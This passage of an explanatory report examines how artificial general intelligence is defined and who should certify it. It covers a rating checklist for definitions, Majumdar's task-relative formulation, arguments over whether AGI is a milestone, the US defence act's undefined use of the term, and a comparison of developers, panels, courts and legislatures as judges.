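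1. Separate the definition from the evidence. Here the definition is outperforming a well-educated adult on cognitive tasks, and the evidence is a set of results on tasks that somebody chose.
2. Rate the definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. Would competent people agree on the result of the test? Does the definition require breadth that nobody can trim after seeing the results? Is it explicit about autonomy? Does it specify the comparison precisely? Does the rule keep its meaning over time? The ratings stay separate, because a total would hide the weak spots.
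3. Record who wrote the definition, who gains from each answer, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule.
4. Apply rival definitions to the same systems.
5. State which unmade choices the verdict depends on.

The table shows the ratings, along with the verdict each definition gives on the invented claim.

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Explicit on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable | Is the claim true? |
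|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
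| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The last row would therefore need newer evidence today.

The invented claim sounds convincing because it refers to a well-educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* uses the same comparison, but requires a system to match that adult in all ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. In the invented claim, the comparison covers a list of tasks that the claimant picked. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can publicly judge whether the claim is true until the claimant specifies the tasks, the comparison and who certifies the result.

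Supporters of the claim could reply that the stricter definitions require too much of a system that already does most of an educated adult's paid work. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing a different definition, but wants supporters to make it openly and disclose what they stand to gain.

The procedure is useful as a checklist, but the ratings are much less reliable. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, invented the claim and did all the scoring, and concedes that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The criteria are also suited to reaching a public verdict. A regulator who wants an early warning might reasonably prefer a cruder definition that sometimes produces false alarms.

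### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the choice of tasks part of the definition. Instead of calling a system A an AGI outright, he writes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where T is the family of tasks, μ is the distribution that gives each task's chance of coming up, Π is the scoring rule, and B is the budget of computing, memory, data, time and tools. A system must satisfy nine conditions under these choices. It has to do well on most tasks, adapt to a new one, benefit from earlier ones, combine skills and cope with small disturbances. It also has to pursue goals, make good use of tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints.

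Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of desk tasks and 10% of physical ones, and the breadth condition requires success at 80% of all tasks. If 90% of the tasks are desk tasks, the system succeeds at 86.5% overall and passes. If half are physical, it succeeds at 52.5% and fails. Whether the same system counts as general therefore depends on the mix of tasks somebody chooses.

Majumdar derives several results from this setup. Some of them need stronger assumptions than his summary suggests.

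| Result, informally | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A system can be AGI under one mix of tasks and not another | It does better at some tasks than at others |
| A slight change of mix can cost a system its AGI status | It fails some task, and the change uses up its remaining allowance for failure |
| Scores on past tasks are a limited guide to new ones | Past and new tasks come independently from the same mix |
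| Under the least favourable mix, a system scores only as well as on its worst task | A finite list of tasks |
| No system can withstand every kind of disturbance | As printed, a rule that allows no failures at all |
| No program can correctly certify every possible system | Rice's theorem applies to systems with limited resources |

Majumdar overstates the point by describing the changes in the second row as "arbitrarily small". That is true only for a system already at the failure limit. If the rule allows 5% failures and a system has none, more than 5% of the new mix must consist of tasks it fails for it to break the rule. If it already fails 4% of the time, adding slightly over 1% of such tasks is enough.

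The result about past tasks is a standard one from learning theory. The expected gap between a system's average score on n practice tasks and its average score on new ones is at most √(2I/n), where scores run from 0 to 1 and I measures how much the trained system reflects those particular practice tasks. If I is 2, the expected gap is at most 0.2 after 100 tasks and 0.02 after 10,000. A smaller I therefore makes practice results a better guide to new tasks from the same mix. This counts against Majumdar's inference that practice results can't reliably show broad transfer when I is small.

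Majumdar's most dramatic claim is that no computer program can certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no single program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. But Majumdar's systems have limited time and memory, and he doesn't show that the theorem covers them. With a short list of tasks and a strict time limit, a tester could run the system on every task.

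Even if the theorem applies, it only rules out a perfect method for all systems, so it could still be possible to judge a particular system well. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if an AI must certify that its successor is an AGI. A company could instead test the successor on a large sample of tasks and accept a small chance of error.

The result in the first row is the simplest and most useful. Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors" when they don't specify the tasks, and by that standard a forecast with detailed resolution criteria is acceptable. A relative definition doesn't have to be arbitrary, either. "All the paid work done in France in 2025" is a sensible mix of tasks, and people could argue about whether it is the right one.

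### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that a declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act, because AGI isn't a milestone. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked and which helped bring the Second World War to a quick end. They expect that the arrival of AGI won't be observable and that its effects won't be immediate.

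They argue that no single improvement would stand out as the arrival of AGI. As an example, they imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and use it to beat everyone. It would arguably meet several definitions of AGI, yet it would probably fail at many real jobs and couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training.

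Narayanan and Kapoor think people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect, because its effects depend on how they use it after its release. Those effects would come slowly, as they did with electricity, because companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws.

Investors barely reacted to Jensen Huang's announcement in September 2026, which supports their argument. But a declaration can have immediate effects if people have arranged for it to. Until April 2026, for example, a verified declaration by OpenAI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about dangerous abilities than about jobs, because a system that can break into well-protected computers could do harm as soon as someone misuses it. A developer can still respond to such an ability without deciding whether the system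 is AGI, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers with a comparison to driving from Edinburgh to London. The driver knows which way to go and roughly how long the trip will take, even if nobody can say exactly where London begins. Similarly, a government can prepare for AI that does most desk work without knowing the exact day it will arrive.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a blurred boundary makes AGI meaningless, but it is less help to a court that has to decide whether a contract ended on a particular day. It also assumes that everyone has the same goal. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) distinguishes contested concepts from vague ones. "Tall" is vague because people agree that it concerns height but not where it starts. People who argue about AGI often disagree about what to measure. The same work may bring AI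 closer to several definitions of AGI at first, but developers would eventually have to choose between them.

### Who gains from a vague term

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the vagueness of the term "AGI" serves the people who sell the technology, and that its definitions mostly suit the finances of those trying to build it or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They say the promise of AGI attracts private investment and public money and helps its promoters avoid accountability. They cite the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also connect such promises to efforts to limit regulation, such as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

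It is hard to hold a company to a promise when nobody knows what would fulfil it. OpenAI's conduct fits the charge fairly well, since it denied in court that GPT-4 was AGI and later welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" without defining AGI.

But precise definitions can serve sellers too. Hanna and Bender themselves describe the $100 billion profit test as much better defined than the others, and that test protected investors. Researchers with nothing to sell also disagree about AGI, so companies benefit from confusion they only partly created. A self-interested definition may still be good, so Aguilera Briones records interests separately from the ratings.

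### Does any law define AGI?

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, uses the term AGI without defining it. Section 1535 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) mentions AGI four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies.

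A Senate bill of July 2025, S. 2604, proposed a nearly identical committee and did define AGI. The version on congress.wiki describes AI systems with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most" cognitive tasks. This definition is loose because "most" raises the same counting problem as it does in OpenAI's charter, and "potential" might cover a system that can't yet do the tasks but could after more training.

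The omission matters less because the committee doesn't have to declare that AGI has arrived. Its job is to plan for AGI, study what rival countries are doing and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, though it was due to be created by 1 April. They also note that it has no staff or budget of its own.

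Congress may ask for more work on AGI without defining it. *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (With Honor, 2026) lists proposals to add China's progress towards AGI to an annual military report and to make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for threats from AGI. An official writing the military report would have to choose a definition, and the choice could make China look years closer to AGI or years further from it.

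Laws define some related terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* quotes a definition of AI from a US act of 2020, which starts with "a machine-based system". Aspen Digital lists the main types of legal definition, including the EU's "general-purpose" AI, which concerns models with many possible uses. A model can meet this requirement of breadth without matching people at any particular task. The best-known US provision on AGI does not define the term, though some other law, perhaps in a US state or another country, may do so.

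### Comparing the possible judges

Anyone who applies a definition needs to understand AI, be able to examine the system, and have little to gain from either answer. No candidate for this role is strong on all three.

| Judge | Expertise | Access to the system | Interest in the answer | Effect of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system best | Full, including unreleased models | Very large | Mostly publicity |
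| Independent panel | Depends on its members | Whatever the developer allows | Small, if the developer doesn't choose or pay the members | Whatever a contract or law attaches to it |
| Benchmark organisation | Strong on its own test | Can run the model, but rarely sees its training | Wants people to use its test | A score that others interpret |
| Court | Relies on expert witnesses | Can order the parties to hand over evidence | Very small | Binds the parties |
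| Legislature | Relies on staff and hearings | Can demand testimony | Political | Can bind everyone under its laws |
| Forecasting panel | Broad | Mostly public information | Mixed; some members work in the industry | Settles a forecast |

Developers know the most about their models but have the worst conflict of interest in judging them. Their safety rules show how they make these judgments. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision about its risk thresholds, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a record of changes to its rules, and says it wants outside review.

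An independent panel reduces the conflict of interest but depends on the developer for access and for permission to publish, as METR did at Anthropic. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 also had the weakness that the public could not read the whole contract or appeal a decision.

Benchmark organisations can publish their rules in advance and treat every company alike. Their verdicts cover only what their tests measure. ARC Prize acknowledged this limit when it declined to call Astra AGI. These organisations also write the next test, which gives them some power over how long it remains unsettled whether AGI has been reached.

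A court can compel a company to disclose information that a panel could only request, but judges decide only the dispute before them. If a court had granted Elon Musk's request for a ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI, it would have interpreted the wording of one contract, and a later court interpreting a different contract could have reached the opposite answer.

Legislatures could define AGI for everyone, but mistakes would then have serious consequences. Basumallik and colleagues warn that standards in legislation can quickly become outdated and are then hard to change. In 2020, Metaculus named the SAT and a 1980s video game as tests, and a law that had done the same would already look dated. A legislature could instead state the rule's purpose in law and let an agency update the test.

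Forecasting panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which decides by majority, have the least power. This may help them be frank, but most panelists can't inspect an unreleased model.

Most countries, including the 19 in a Latin American AI index, use definitions and benchmarks that companies and institutions elsewhere write and can revise. Aguilera Briones points out that those 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment. Sharing definitions saves a small country the cost of writing its own and lets it compare its results with other countries'. Aguilera Briones wants each government to have enough experts to check an imported definition, dispute how others apply it and refuse a revision that doesn't suit the country, rather than invent a rival definition. That would cost far less than building a leading AI model.
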